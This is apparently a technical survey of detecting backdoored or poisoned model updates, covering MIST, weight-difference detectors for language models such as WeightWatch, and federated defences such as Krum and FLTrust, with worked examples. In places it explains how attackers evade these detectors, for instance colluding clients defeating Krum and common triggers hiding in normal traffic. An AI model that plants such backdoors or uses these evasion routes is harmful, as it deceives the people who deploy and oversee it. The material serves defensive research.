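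When a real update arrives, the defender computes the same list of distances between the trusted version $M^0$ and the candidate $M^1$, again using only clean images. The method relies on a backdoor changing how the model processes ordinary images, even though its accuracy on them stays the same. Backdoors usually do this, and the distances separated poisoned from clean fine-tunes with an average AUC of 0.95 across eight attacks and four datasets. The AUC was 1.00 for every attack on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it averaged 0.85, with a low of 0.74.

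### From distances to a verdict

MIST next has to turn a list of distances into one score. From the reference table it computes the mean distance for each class, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\hat\Sigma$, which records how much each class's distance varies and which classes vary together. The score of an update with distances $x$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference,

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

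If the classes vary independently, the formula reduces to taking the number of standard deviations each class's distance lies from its mean, squaring it, and adding up the squares.

For example, a model might have two classes (the numbers are again invented). In the practice updates, the mean distances are 0.10 and 0.12, both variances are 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02), and the covariance is zero. The threshold is 13.82, the value that a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds 0.1% of the time.

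| Update's distances | Class 1 | Class 2 | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.16, 0.13) | $(0.06/0.02)^2=9$ | $(0.01/0.02)^2=0.25$ | 9.25 | passes |
| (0.18, 0.15) | $(0.08/0.02)^2=16$ | $(0.03/0.02)^2=2.25$ | 18.25 | flagged |

The update in the upper row passes even though its first distance is three standard deviations above normal, which is rare for a single measurement. With a threshold this strict, the detector accepts updates that deviate considerably from normal.

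The score ignores the direction of a deviation. An update with distances (0.02, 0.12) scores 16 and triggers the alarm because it changed the model too little. A backdoor is unlikely to look like this, but an owner might still want to know why a supposed fine-tune barely changed the model.

Covariance matters when classes tend to move together. If the means and variances stay the same but the two distances have a correlation of 0.8, a practice update with a large change in one class usually has a large change in the other. An update at (0.14, 0.16) is two standard deviations high in both classes and scores only 4.4. An update at (0.14, 0.08) is two standard deviations high in one class and two low in the other, and scores 40. Engineers who monitor factories rely on the same effect. The textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* illustrates that a product can be within the normal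 range on each of two correlated measurements and still be a very unusual combination.

### Fifteen updates and 43 classes

The threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are classes, and MIST sets it so that 0.1% of clean updates should exceed it. This rate holds if clean distances follow a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and covariance the defender knows exactly, but the defender must estimate both from only 15 practice updates.

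For GTSRB, which has 43 classes, the covariance matrix contains 43 variances and 903 distinct covariances. Fifteen points are too few to determine these 946 numbers. A more serious problem is that, once the mean has been subtracted, 15 points vary in at most 14 directions. The estimated covariance matrix $S$ therefore shows zero variance in at least 29 directions and has no inverse, so computing $D^2$ would require dividing by zero.

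MIST gets round this with a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,S+\rho\,m\,I.$$

Here $m$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula for $\rho$ gives the simple matrix more weight when the data are too few or too noisy to trust $S$. The corrected matrix always has an inverse. But in the 29 directions in which the practice updates never varied, the assumed variance is $\rho m$, which comes from the correction rather than from observations of clean training. The score of an update that deviates in those directions depends on this assumed value.

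Quality engineers have a formula for what estimation does to such a threshold. According to *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, if the mean and covariance come from $m$ earlier observations of $p$ quantities, the limit should rise from the chi-squared value to

$$\frac{p(m+1)(m-1)}{m(m-p)}\,F_{p,\,m-p},$$

where $F_{p,\,m-p}$ is the corresponding cut-off of the F distribution. With two classes and 15 practice updates, the limit for a 0.1% false positive rate works out at about 28.3. At the chi-squared limit of 13.82, the real rate would be about 1.4%, and the update that scored 18.25 in the example would have passed under the corrected limit. With ten classes the gap is far worse: without shrinkage, the chi-squared threshold would flag about 54% of clean updates. With 43 classes the formula doesn't exist, because $m-p$ is negative.

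These figures describe the test without shrinkage, so they aren't MIST's own false positive rates. They do show how much error the shrinkage has to correct. No comparable formula exists for the test with shrinkage and so few observations, so the 0.1% is a nominal setting. MIST flagged no clean model in the experiments, but the clean counts repeat across attacks, so there seem to have been only ten clean models per dataset, 40 in all. Zero false alarms in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A defender could add to this evidence by leaving out one practice update at a time and scoring it against the other 14, but 15 such checks are also too few to establish a rate near one in a thousand.

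### Results after a single update

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST with ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each combination of dataset and attack, they fine-tuned ten poisoned models using the default settings of a public attack library. The table shows how many of those ten models MIST flagged.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | CelebA |
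|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | fixed visible patch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Blended | faint pattern over the image | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Input-Aware | different for every image | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Refool | imitation of a reflection | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| SIG | faint wave pattern | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| SSBA | invisible, different for every image | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| TrojanNN | synthetic pattern | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
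| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

MIST caught 286 of 320 poisoned updates, or 89%. Pasini and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.95, which is higher because half of the verdicts were on clean models, and MIST got all of those right. MIST did worst against WaNet on CelebA, where it missed half of the poisoned models, and SIG on SVHN, where it missed four of ten. On CelebA as a whole, it missed 23 of 80. Pasini and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the images, which makes both training and poisoning harder. A varied dataset also lets clean updates differ more from one another, so a poisoned update is more likely to fall within the normal range.

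MIST was compared with Neural Cleanse, ABS and FeatuRE, which all try to reconstruct the trigger or otherwise provoke the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in the pixels, while FeatuRE searches among the model's internal features. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for suspicious effects on the output.

| Detector | Accuracy | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
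|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.95 | 89% | 0 of 40 |
| FeatuRE | 0.75 | 64% | 6 of 40 |
| ABS | 0.73 | 53% | 3 of 40 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.64 | 58% | 12 of 40 |

The reconstruction methods gave inconsistent results, as expected of detectors designed around a certain kind of trigger. FeatuRE flagged every SIG model on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the ten clean GTSRB models, perhaps because a model with 43 classes offers many chances for one class to look odd. MIST had the best or joint-best accuracy in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was WaNet on CelebA, where FeatuRE caught all ten poisoned models but also flagged four of the ten clean ones.

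The comparison isn't quite fair, for a reason Pasini and colleagues acknowledge. MIST uses a clean earlier version of the model, which is known to be one fine-tune away from the version under test, while the other three get only a finished model and some clean images. It is hard to say how much of MIST's lead comes from its histograms and how much from having an earlier version to compare against, because the experiments include no baseline that uses that version in a cruder way, such as measuring how far the weights moved.

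They don't include an adaptive attacker either. Every poisoned model came from an attack designed without MIST in mind, and no attacker tried to keep the histograms close to normal while planting the backdoor. The choice of layer also depended partly on known attacks. Pasini and colleagues chose a late layer on the advice of earlier work, then found in preliminary experiments that adding others made detection worse, which they could only test with poisoned models. The practice updates represent a single step from a trusted version, so false alarms become more common after further clean updates.

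### Clean fine-tunes of a language model

Retraining a language model from scratch is usually infeasible, but the defender can fine-tune the trusted base model several times on clean data. The defender needs these extra runs even though subtracting the base model's weights from the update's weights isolates the change exactly, because that difference alone doesn't show what a clean change looks like.

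*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows why this subtraction isn't enough. Its method gives each of about 50,000 tokens a score for how strongly the weight change acts on that token. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, these raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what they measure is a property of the base model, which amplifies the same tokens whatever the fine-tuning data. The method therefore computes the scores for every pair of clean fine-tunes and uses each token's mean and standard deviation to standardise the suspect's score. Without this step, it recovered no triggers. To take invented numbers, a token with a raw score of 9, a clean mean of 8 and a clean standard deviation of 1 gets a standardised score of 1, which is unremarkable. A token with a raw score of only 3 gets 8 if its clean mean is 1 and its clean standard deviation is 0.25.

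Five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model are enough, and the fine-tunes can come from tasks other than the defender's. With so few, some tokens will have nearly identical scores in all the clean pairs by chance, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would make them look extreme. The method therefore raises any standard deviation below the 20th percentile to the value at that percentile. This is a cruder form of the shrinkage in MIST, which also addresses the tendency of small samples to make clean training look more uniform than it is.

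The method scores each token at several points in the network and keeps the highest score. The highest of several scores is larger than a typical one, so the method compares it with maximum scores computed the same way for the clean pairs.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* gives the language model reviewer its clean reference as counts. The defender makes 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes, and each row in the summary of the weight change states how many of them show the same effect. In one backdoored update, the row for "test", the ending of the host names in the tasks, shows that the update promotes the word "invalid" there and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes does. A count of zero doesn't prove there is a backdoor. A row on the same page about a comma and some common code symbols also has a count of zero, so the reviewer still has to judge what each row means. The approach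 failed on LoRA adapters, where the reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from the weights. It flagged 41 of them when it instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks.

The clean fine-tunes in that study used the same kind of tasks and the same training settings as the updates under review. A defender who receives updates from an outside supplier may not be able to match them this closely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* found that, before rescaling, clean models trained at a different learning rate can look anomalous.

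### A reference model trained on public data

A defender without a trusted earlier version of the model can train a substitute. Raza, Li and colleagues did this in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022), for a federated server that has a public dataset covering every class in the task. Their method evaluates each client's model separately, instead of comparing clients with one another as many federated defences do, and the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

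The server trains a reference model on the public data, using the same architecture as the clients. It then runs the public training examples through this model and records, for each example, the input, the activations of the last convolutional layer and the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The server fits a one-class support vector machine to these records. This method draws a boundary around most of the points in a single set and can then label any new point as inside or outside it.

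When a client sends its weights, the server loads them into the reference architecture, runs the public test examples, and finds the percentage that falls outside the boundary, $h$. It rejects the client's model if

$$h > h_{\text{test}}+\lvert h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{train}}\rvert,$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the same percentage for the reference model itself, on the examples that the boundary was fitted to and on the held-out ones. In a task that recognises human activities from motion sensors, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 20% and the difference was 10 points, so the threshold was 30%. In a task that classifies heartbeats, it was 15 plus 10, or 25%.

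Raza and colleagues simulated two honest clients and one malicious client, who tried eight attacks on each task. Four attacks corrupted the training data, for example by shuffling labels, and four corrupted the weights, for example by reversing their signs. The share of examples that fell outside the boundary was 10% to 24% for the honest clients and 48% to 100% for the malicious one. The server rejected all the malicious models and accepted all the honest ones. The honest clients sometimes came close to the threshold, with one heartbeat model at 22.1% against a limit of 25%.

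These crude attacks all aimed to damage the global model, and a server with clean test data could have noticed many of them from a drop in accuracy. None planted a backdoor, so the experiments do not show whether the boundary would catch a model that behaves normally on every public example. The threat model assumes that attackers have full knowledge of the detector, but the tested attacks did not use that knowledge. Raza and colleagues also say that the method will miss small amounts of poison, which could become serious if many clients cooperate.

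Raza and colleagues fit their boundary to thousands of examples, so they avoid MIST's problem of estimating hundreds of quantities from 15 observations. But all of these examples passed through one model, so the clean reference shows how that model responds to different inputs but not how much honest models differ from one another. The margin in the threshold, which is the gap between training and test examples, substitutes for that missing variation. It was sufficient for two honest clients that each had 40–50% fewer examples of one class, but there is no particular reason why it should be the right size in general. The public data must also stay representative, which Raza and colleagues consider unrealistic for rare diseases or fast-changing viruses.

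### Checking inputs at run time

The defender can also deploy the update before deciding whether it is poisoned. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduces WeightWatch, a method for language models that checks each input to the updated model as it arrives. WeightWatch needs the base model's weights but no clean fine-tunes, and it learns what is normal from the updated model's ordinary traffic.

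WeightWatch first subtracts the base model's weights from the update's. In each layer, it takes the change in two matrices, the output projection of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block, because these write directly to the model's running internal state. It computes the singular value decomposition of each change and keeps the output directions with the 20 largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer. The idea is that fine-tuning a model to respond to a trigger makes it add something new to its internal state, and that this will show up among the strongest directions of change.

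The defender then runs normal conversations through the updated model. For each word or word fragment, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and each direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, −1 if they are opposite). It records the lowest and highest values for each direction and later flags any prompt that produces even one value outside these ranges. For example, if the range for one direction is −0.08 to 0.11 after thousands of conversations, WeightWatch flags a prompt that produces 0.35.

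With more than a thousand directions to check, one might expect constant false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan prove a bound on them that requires very little. Consider one direction and $n$ normal inputs, of which $n-1$ have already set the range and one is new. If all $n$ come from the same source, in no special order, each is equally likely to have the highest value. The new input therefore has probability $1/n$ of exceeding the range at the top and, by the same reasoning, probability $1/n$ of falling below it at the bottom. That makes $2/n$ for one direction. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so for $t$ directions

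$$P(\text{false alarm})\le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated on about 45,000 conversations and left out the last three layers. For a model with 32 layers, $t$ is $29\times 40=1{,}160$, and the bound is about 5%. Because WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for the user's words and the model's own, the bound is closer to 10%. The measured rates were much lower, from 0.2% to 0.7% on held-out conversations and below 0.4% on exam questions. One likely reason is that the directions overlap, so a single odd conversation falls outside many ranges at once, whereas the bound counts each one separately. WeightWatch also allows a small tolerance around each range.

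Unlike MIST's threshold, this bound doesn't need a normal distribution or an estimate of covariance. It does need new traffic to resemble the calibration traffic, so it would fail if users moved on to different topics. The guarantee also depends on the number of calibration samples. A defender who has 15 practice updates and flags any update that scores higher than all of them can guarantee a false positive rate of at most one in 16, or about 6%. Getting a lower guarantee from 15 observations requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and MIST's 0.1% rests entirely on that kind of assumption. WeightWatch can do better because conversations are easier to collect in large numbers than training runs.

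In eight of nine groups of models, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. The triggers made the models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. The groups included LoRA adapters, full fine-tunes and models that attackers had poisoned through reinforcement learning from human feedback. On each of five models poisoned this last way, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while BEAT, a detector that only queries the model, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a 2% false positive rate. As with MIST, part of WeightWatch's lead must come from having the base model to compare with.

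The ninth case was a LoRA adapter with three alternative triggers. WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts, and 67% after the model had completed its answer. The paper's introduction gives a range of 93% to 100% for flagged completions, which excludes this adapter. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the triggers caused the low rates, because two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversation. If the calibration traffic contains the trigger, the backdoor's activity becomes part of the normal range. They trained another adapter with three rare triggers, and the share of prompts flagged rose to 53%. But the share of completions flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so common triggers can't be the whole explanation.

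WeightWatch was also worse at detecting a backdoor when the poisoned model was poorly trained. In an earlier version of the experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned models on a small, inconsistent dataset, and the models gave incoherent answers. For a backdoor that needed two trigger words together, WeightWatch flagged 38% of prompts and 56% of completions. Both figures rose to 100% after the team rebuilt the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan state that their method is not robust against an attacker who knows about it, and they didn't measure how it performs against one.

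A defender who would rather decide before deployment can try to read the same directions. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated each direction into a ranked list of the words it promotes. Their best weight-based variant placed a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all built on one language model with four billion parameters. This ranking is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a detector because the researchers had to know which word to look for.

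For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, with the trigger included but normal answers throughout. This comparison undermined two apparent successes. Refusal words ranked high in an adapter that complied with harmful requests, but the control gave a similar result. A method that looks for the trigger by finding the tokens the update has learned to respond to ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where it didn't change the model's answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that such a score shows which tokens the fine-tuned model learned to recognize, and that someone still has to test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's behavior. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train these controls. Ordinary clean fine-tunes can show which changes are typical of harmless training, but not whether an unusual phrase in the supplier's data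 was innocent.

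## How are suspicious updates found among many clients?

Most federated servers have neither a record of clean updates nor the kind of public data that Raza and colleagues used, so their anomaly-based detectors need something else to compare updates with. Some detectors compare each client's update with those of other clients in the same round, which assumes that most clients are honest. Some compare it with the client's own past updates, which assumes that clients were honest at the start. Others compare it with an update that the server computes on a small amount of trusted data, which assumes that this data resembles the clients' data. The server can't easily check any of these assumptions.

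### The other clients in the round

Comparing clients with one another is an idea from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" machine is one that may behave in any way, through fault or malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a server which averages its clients' updates can't tolerate even one such machine. A client that knows the others' updates can choose its own to make the average anything it likes. Selecting the update closest to all the others also fails if two clients collude. One sends a huge update that moves the centre of the group far away, and the other sends an update near the new centre.

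Their method, Krum, looks only at near neighbours. (Its namesake is a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) Suppose that $n$ clients send updates $V_1,\dots,V_n$ and that at most $f$ of the clients are malicious. Client $i$ gets the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

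With five clients and one attacker, $n-f-2=2$, so each score is the sum of the two smallest squared distances. The invented example below uses a model with two weights. The four honest clients send updates that raise the second weight, and the attacker sends one that lowers it. The last column shows what happens when an accomplice joins and sends the same update as the attacker.

| Client | Update | Score with one attacker | Score with two attackers |
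|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (4, 1) | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Honest B | (5, 3) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Honest C | (3, 4) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Honest D | (6, 5) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Attacker | (4, −2) | 9 + 26 = 35 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Accomplice | (4, −2) | – | 0 + 9 = 9 |

With one attacker, Krum selects B. It would still select B if the attacker sent (4, −20), which would pull a plain average of the second weight down to −1.4. With the accomplice, two of the six clients are attackers, so each score still uses two neighbours. But each attacker now has the other at distance zero and needs only one honest client nearby. The attackers' score of 9 is lower than B's 10, so Krum selects their update and the global model moves the wrong way.

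Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it requires $2f+2<n$, which means at least five clients for one attacker and seven for two. When this condition holds, every attacker's list of neighbours must include at least two honest clients, however closely the attackers cooperate. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant that keeps one more neighbour and has a guarantee whenever fewer than half the clients are malicious. In the six-client example, this variant would use three neighbours and choose B, with a score of 15 against the attackers' 35.

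Neither guarantee means that the chosen update is good. For the variant, the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 100 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for ten attackers, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49. The bound is also only as tight as the honest clients' agreement with one another. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which is reasonable for machines in a data centre that share a dataset but not for phones with different owners. Even then, their formula for 100 clients and ten attackers requires honest updates to stray from the true gradient, the update that the full data would call for, by less than about 5% of its length. Ordinary training on small batches of data can easily be noisier than that, so Krum's practical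 record matters more than its proof. An honest client with unusual data, meanwhile, looks just like an outlier.

Honest clients also have to be the majority in each round, and a majority across all clients doesn't ensure this. Suppose a server draws ten clients at random from 100, of whom ten are malicious. Krum's condition allows at most three attackers among the ten, but about one round in 120 will contain four or more.

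The server must also guess $f$, a problem that *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses for Krum and other rules. If the guess is far too low, honest clients' lists of neighbours must include attackers, who can then inflate the honest scores by sending distant updates. A high guess is safer but wasteful. Trimmed mean, another early rule, drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest client values for each weight and averages the rest. A server that prepares for 30 attackers among 100 clients would discard 60 values for every weight.

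### A client's own past

If attackers may outnumber honest clients, other clients' updates can't serve as a reference for judging an update. In *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023) use each client's history instead. They reason that honest training follows a regular course, so an honest client's next model should be easier to predict than an attacker's.

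Their filter, FLANDERS, works on whole local models, which differ from the updates only by the global model that every client started from. In round $t$, the server arranges the models as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row per weight. It then forecasts this matrix from the previous one and scores each client $c$ by the squared error of its forecast:

$$\hat\Theta_t=A\,\Theta_{t-1}B,\qquad s_c=\lVert\theta_c-\hat\theta_c\rVert^2.$$

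The matrix $A$ describes how the weights influence one another, and $B$ does the same for the clients. The server fits both to recent rounds by least squares. Suppose, for example, that the forecast for a client is (1.8, 0.9). If the client sends (1.7, 1.0), its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If it sends (−1.8, 0.9), its score is 3.6² = 12.96. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores. Since $A$ has a row and a column for every weight, fitting it to a full model would be too slow, so the experiments used a random sample of 500 weights.

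FLANDERS needs the server to accept few or no poisoned models in the first round. The server has no earlier models to forecast from in that round, so Gabrielli and colleagues use Krum or a similar rule instead. If poisoned models got through, later forecasts would treat them as normal. In later rounds, the server replaces any flagged model in its records with an earlier model from the same client or with the current global model, so that an attacker can't make poisoned models look normal by sending them repeatedly.

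In the main experiments, 100 clients all took part in each of 50 rounds. With 80% of them malicious, FLANDERS flagged every attacker and no honest clients, across four attacks and four image datasets. Under one of these attacks, a digit classifier reached 11% accuracy with averaging alone and 84% when FLANDERS filtered the updates first. With 20% malicious, detection was again perfect for three of the attacks. The fourth optimises the poisoned models to push the global model as far off course as possible, and on two of the datasets FLANDERS caught only 13% of these attackers, compared with the 20% that random flagging would have caught.

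These results are less impressive than they look, because precision (the share of flagged clients that are malicious) equals the true positive rate in every case. This happens when a filter flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers, so the experiments seem to have set $k$ to the true number of honest clients. Gabrielli and colleagues present FLANDERS as needing no such knowledge, but a real server would have to choose $k$ somehow. All the attacks were also meant to damage the model rather than plant a backdoor. When the attacker had the same forecasting method and knew exactly which weights the server had sampled, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% with the filter, compared with 25% with plain averaging.

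Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, do without a forecast and simply compare a client's update $u^t$ with its previous one. They use the cosine similarity $S$ of the two updates and charge the client a penalty of

$$(1-S)+\lVert u^t-u^{t-1}\rVert \quad\text{if } S\ge 0.$$

Every client starts with a trust score of 1, and the server subtracts a multiple of the penalty after each round. For example, a client that sends (0.3, 0.4) and then (0.4, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.96, a distance of 0.14 and a penalty of 0.18. If $S$ is negative, trust falls to zero at once. Finally, the server clusters the scores to split the clients into trusted and untrusted groups.

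KeTS never compares clients with each other, so an honest client with unusual data causes it no problems as long as the client stays unusual in the same way. In Gangwal and colleagues' tests against six damaging attacks, KeTS beat the best of four older defences by an average of more than 24% on handwritten digits and 9% on CIFAR-10. The basic method doesn't cover attackers who are consistent from the beginning, such as a client that reverses the sign of its update in every round or one that always trains on the same false labels. Gangwal and colleagues propose an extension for such cases.

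### An update that the server trusts

A server with some clean data can take part in training as if it were a client. In each round of the method that Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed, the server trains the current global model on a small "root dataset" and gets its own update, $g_0$. It gives client $i$, who sends $g_i$, the trust score

$$T_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right),$$

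which is the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

Suppose the server in the Krum example computes $g_0=(4,3)$. The honest clients A to D get trust scores of 0.92, 0.99, 0.96 and 1.00, and the two attackers get 0.45 each. The global update is about (4.1, 1.8). It points in a sensible direction, unlike the (4, −2) that Krum selected, but the attackers still reduce the second number from 2.8 to 1.8. A plain average would reduce it to 1.5. FLTrust's advantage is larger against extreme attacks. An attacker who sent (4, −20) would get a trust score of zero, and one who multiplied an update by 100 would gain nothing, because the rescaling would undo it.

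Cao and colleagues needed fewer than 100 root examples for FLTrust. On one version of a handwritten-digit task, the model's error rate was 4% under every attack they tried. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. FLTrust also doesn't need an honest majority. Its error rate on the digit task stayed at 4% when 60% of the clients colluded, with full knowledge of the training process and an attack optimised against FLTrust.

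FLTrust assumes that the root data is representative, rather than that most clients are honest. Cao and colleagues found that it works well as long as the root data doesn't diverge too much from the clients' combined data, which is hard for a server to verify when it can't see the clients' data. FLTrust has also performed less well in other researchers' tests. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often several methods classified clients correctly when 30% of them were malicious. Against three attacks on five image datasets, FLTrust was right 75% to 89% of the time, compared with 70% for a server that accepted every client.

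Dou and colleagues' own method, SafeFL, replaces the root data with synthetic examples. The server saves the global models from the first 25 or 30 rounds, then adjusts 100 synthetic examples until training on them moves the model from one saved version to a later one much as the clients' real data did. The examples only have to give poisoned models a higher loss than clean ones, so they needn't resemble the real data. The server flags clients whose loss falls outside the largest cluster. This version of SafeFL was right 94% to 100% of the time against the same three attacks, but it relies on both of the other assumptions. To keep poison out of the saved models, the server groups the clients' models in those early rounds and treats the largest group as clean, so an attacker who controlled that group would also shape the synthetic examples.

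A learned detector can use trusted data in another way. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* describes a server that trains a model centrally on public data and collects the resulting updates. Most of the variation among an update's many weights is noise, so the server takes a random sample of the weights and trains a variational autoencoder on the samples. This is a network whose encoder $E$ compresses its input to a few numbers and whose decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the original from them. A client's score is the reconstruction error,

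$$e_i=\lVert x_i-D(E(x_i))\rVert^2.$$

An update unlike those in training loses more information in compression and so gets a higher error score. The server rejects every client whose score is above the round's mean.

This threshold depends on the other clients' errors, although the reference comes from public data. If five clients have errors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 8.0, the mean is 2.44 and the server rejects only the last. Without the fifth client, the mean falls to 1.05 and the server rejects two of the remaining four. A rule like this will reject at least one client in nearly every round, whether or not there is an attack.

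In tests with 20 to 50 attackers among 100 clients per round, the detector removed almost all the effect of sign-flipping, additive-noise and backdoor attacks. The team argued that a small change to an update does little harm and a large one is easy to detect. This is plausible for damage done in a single round, but a backdoor can build up through many small changes, and later experiments showed that this buildup matters.

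### Scoring an update in parts

A single score for a whole update can hide a change to a small part of it. In a made-up example, an update has 1,000 weights, with 990 in the early layers and ten in the classifier, the final layer that chooses a label. An honest client might differ from the typical client by about 1 on each early weight and 0.1 on each classifier weight, for a total squared distance of 990 + 0.1 = 990.1. An attacker who also differs by 1 on each early weight but by 0.5 on each classifier weight has a total of 992.5, only 0.2% more. On the classifier alone, the attacker's squared distance is 2.5, which is 25 times the honest client's 0.1.

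Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, found this problem in real updates, where early layers change more than deep ones. Their detector scores four descriptions of each update separately:

- the sign of every weight change, which reveals a client that has reversed its update
- each client's rank among the clients on every weight, which gives small and large weights an equal say
- the classifier, where training on false labels leaves most of its effect
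- the feature extractor (the layers before the classifier), where most backdoors appear

FLTracer projects its descriptions of the signs, the ranks and the classifier each onto the direction in which clients vary most, which gives one number per client for each description. It then applies the median-based outlier test that Neural Cleanse uses on patch sizes, with a cut-off of 2.5.

The feature extractor is harder to check, because honest clients with unusual data can look backdoored there. FLTracer compares each client's pattern with the round's median pattern and usually treats an outlier as only a candidate. It then checks the candidate's past with a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a changing quantity from noisy earlier measurements. It clears a candidate whose pattern has always been odd, but not one whose pattern has suddenly changed. Like FLANDERS, the check assumes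 that clients are honest at first, and it needs three rounds of records to fit each client's filter.

Zhang and colleagues report an average true positive rate of 96.88% and a false positive rate of 2.67% when clients held different kinds of data. They attribute the gain partly to the split. Each description responds to a different kind of attack, so the results give some indication of what the attacker did, as well as which client did it.

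### When clients come and go

Many of these experiments had every client take part in every round. Real servers usually select a small random sample, and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoor attacks and defences under that condition. For CIFAR-10, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round. For FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, each of 3,550 writers was a client, and the server selected 30 per round. One client in ten was malicious and poisoned its update whenever the server selected it. The attackers didn't know how the server combined updates. The server had no clean data, which excluded FLTrust because it requires some.

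The table shows the attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack, as a percentage.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, Krum | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 5.1 | 65.2 | 0.2 |
| Patch split among attackers | 37.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rare natural inputs | 46.6 | 32.5 | 91.6 | 96.5 |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9 | 31.9 | 60.1 | 3.4 |
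| Generated by a trained network (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

Krum, the oldest method here, still works well against a fixed patch, including in a CIFAR-10 test with attackers present in about two-thirds of the rounds. However, it lowers ordinary accuracy when there is no attack, to 68.2% from 74.8% with plain averaging. Trimmed mean did worse than no defence against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of 82.6%. Dao and colleagues explain that the attackers poison only a little of their data, so no single update looks extreme enough to trim.

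The ranking changes when all the attackers strike in one round and enlarge their updates to overwrite the global model. On CIFAR-10, Krum then let through a backdoor with a 75.8% success rate. The enlarged updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, like those of the attacker and accomplice in the example above. With ten attackers and normally ten places, such a round may not have had an honest majority either. Trimmed mean kept the success rate to 0.8%, and limiting the length of every update kept it to zero. A simple method can therefore be enough against either style of attack, but the server's operator has to know which one to expect. One rule, which adjusts each weight's change according to how far the clients agree on its sign, did fairly well against a fixed patch in both styles, but its accuracy without any attack was 27.9%.

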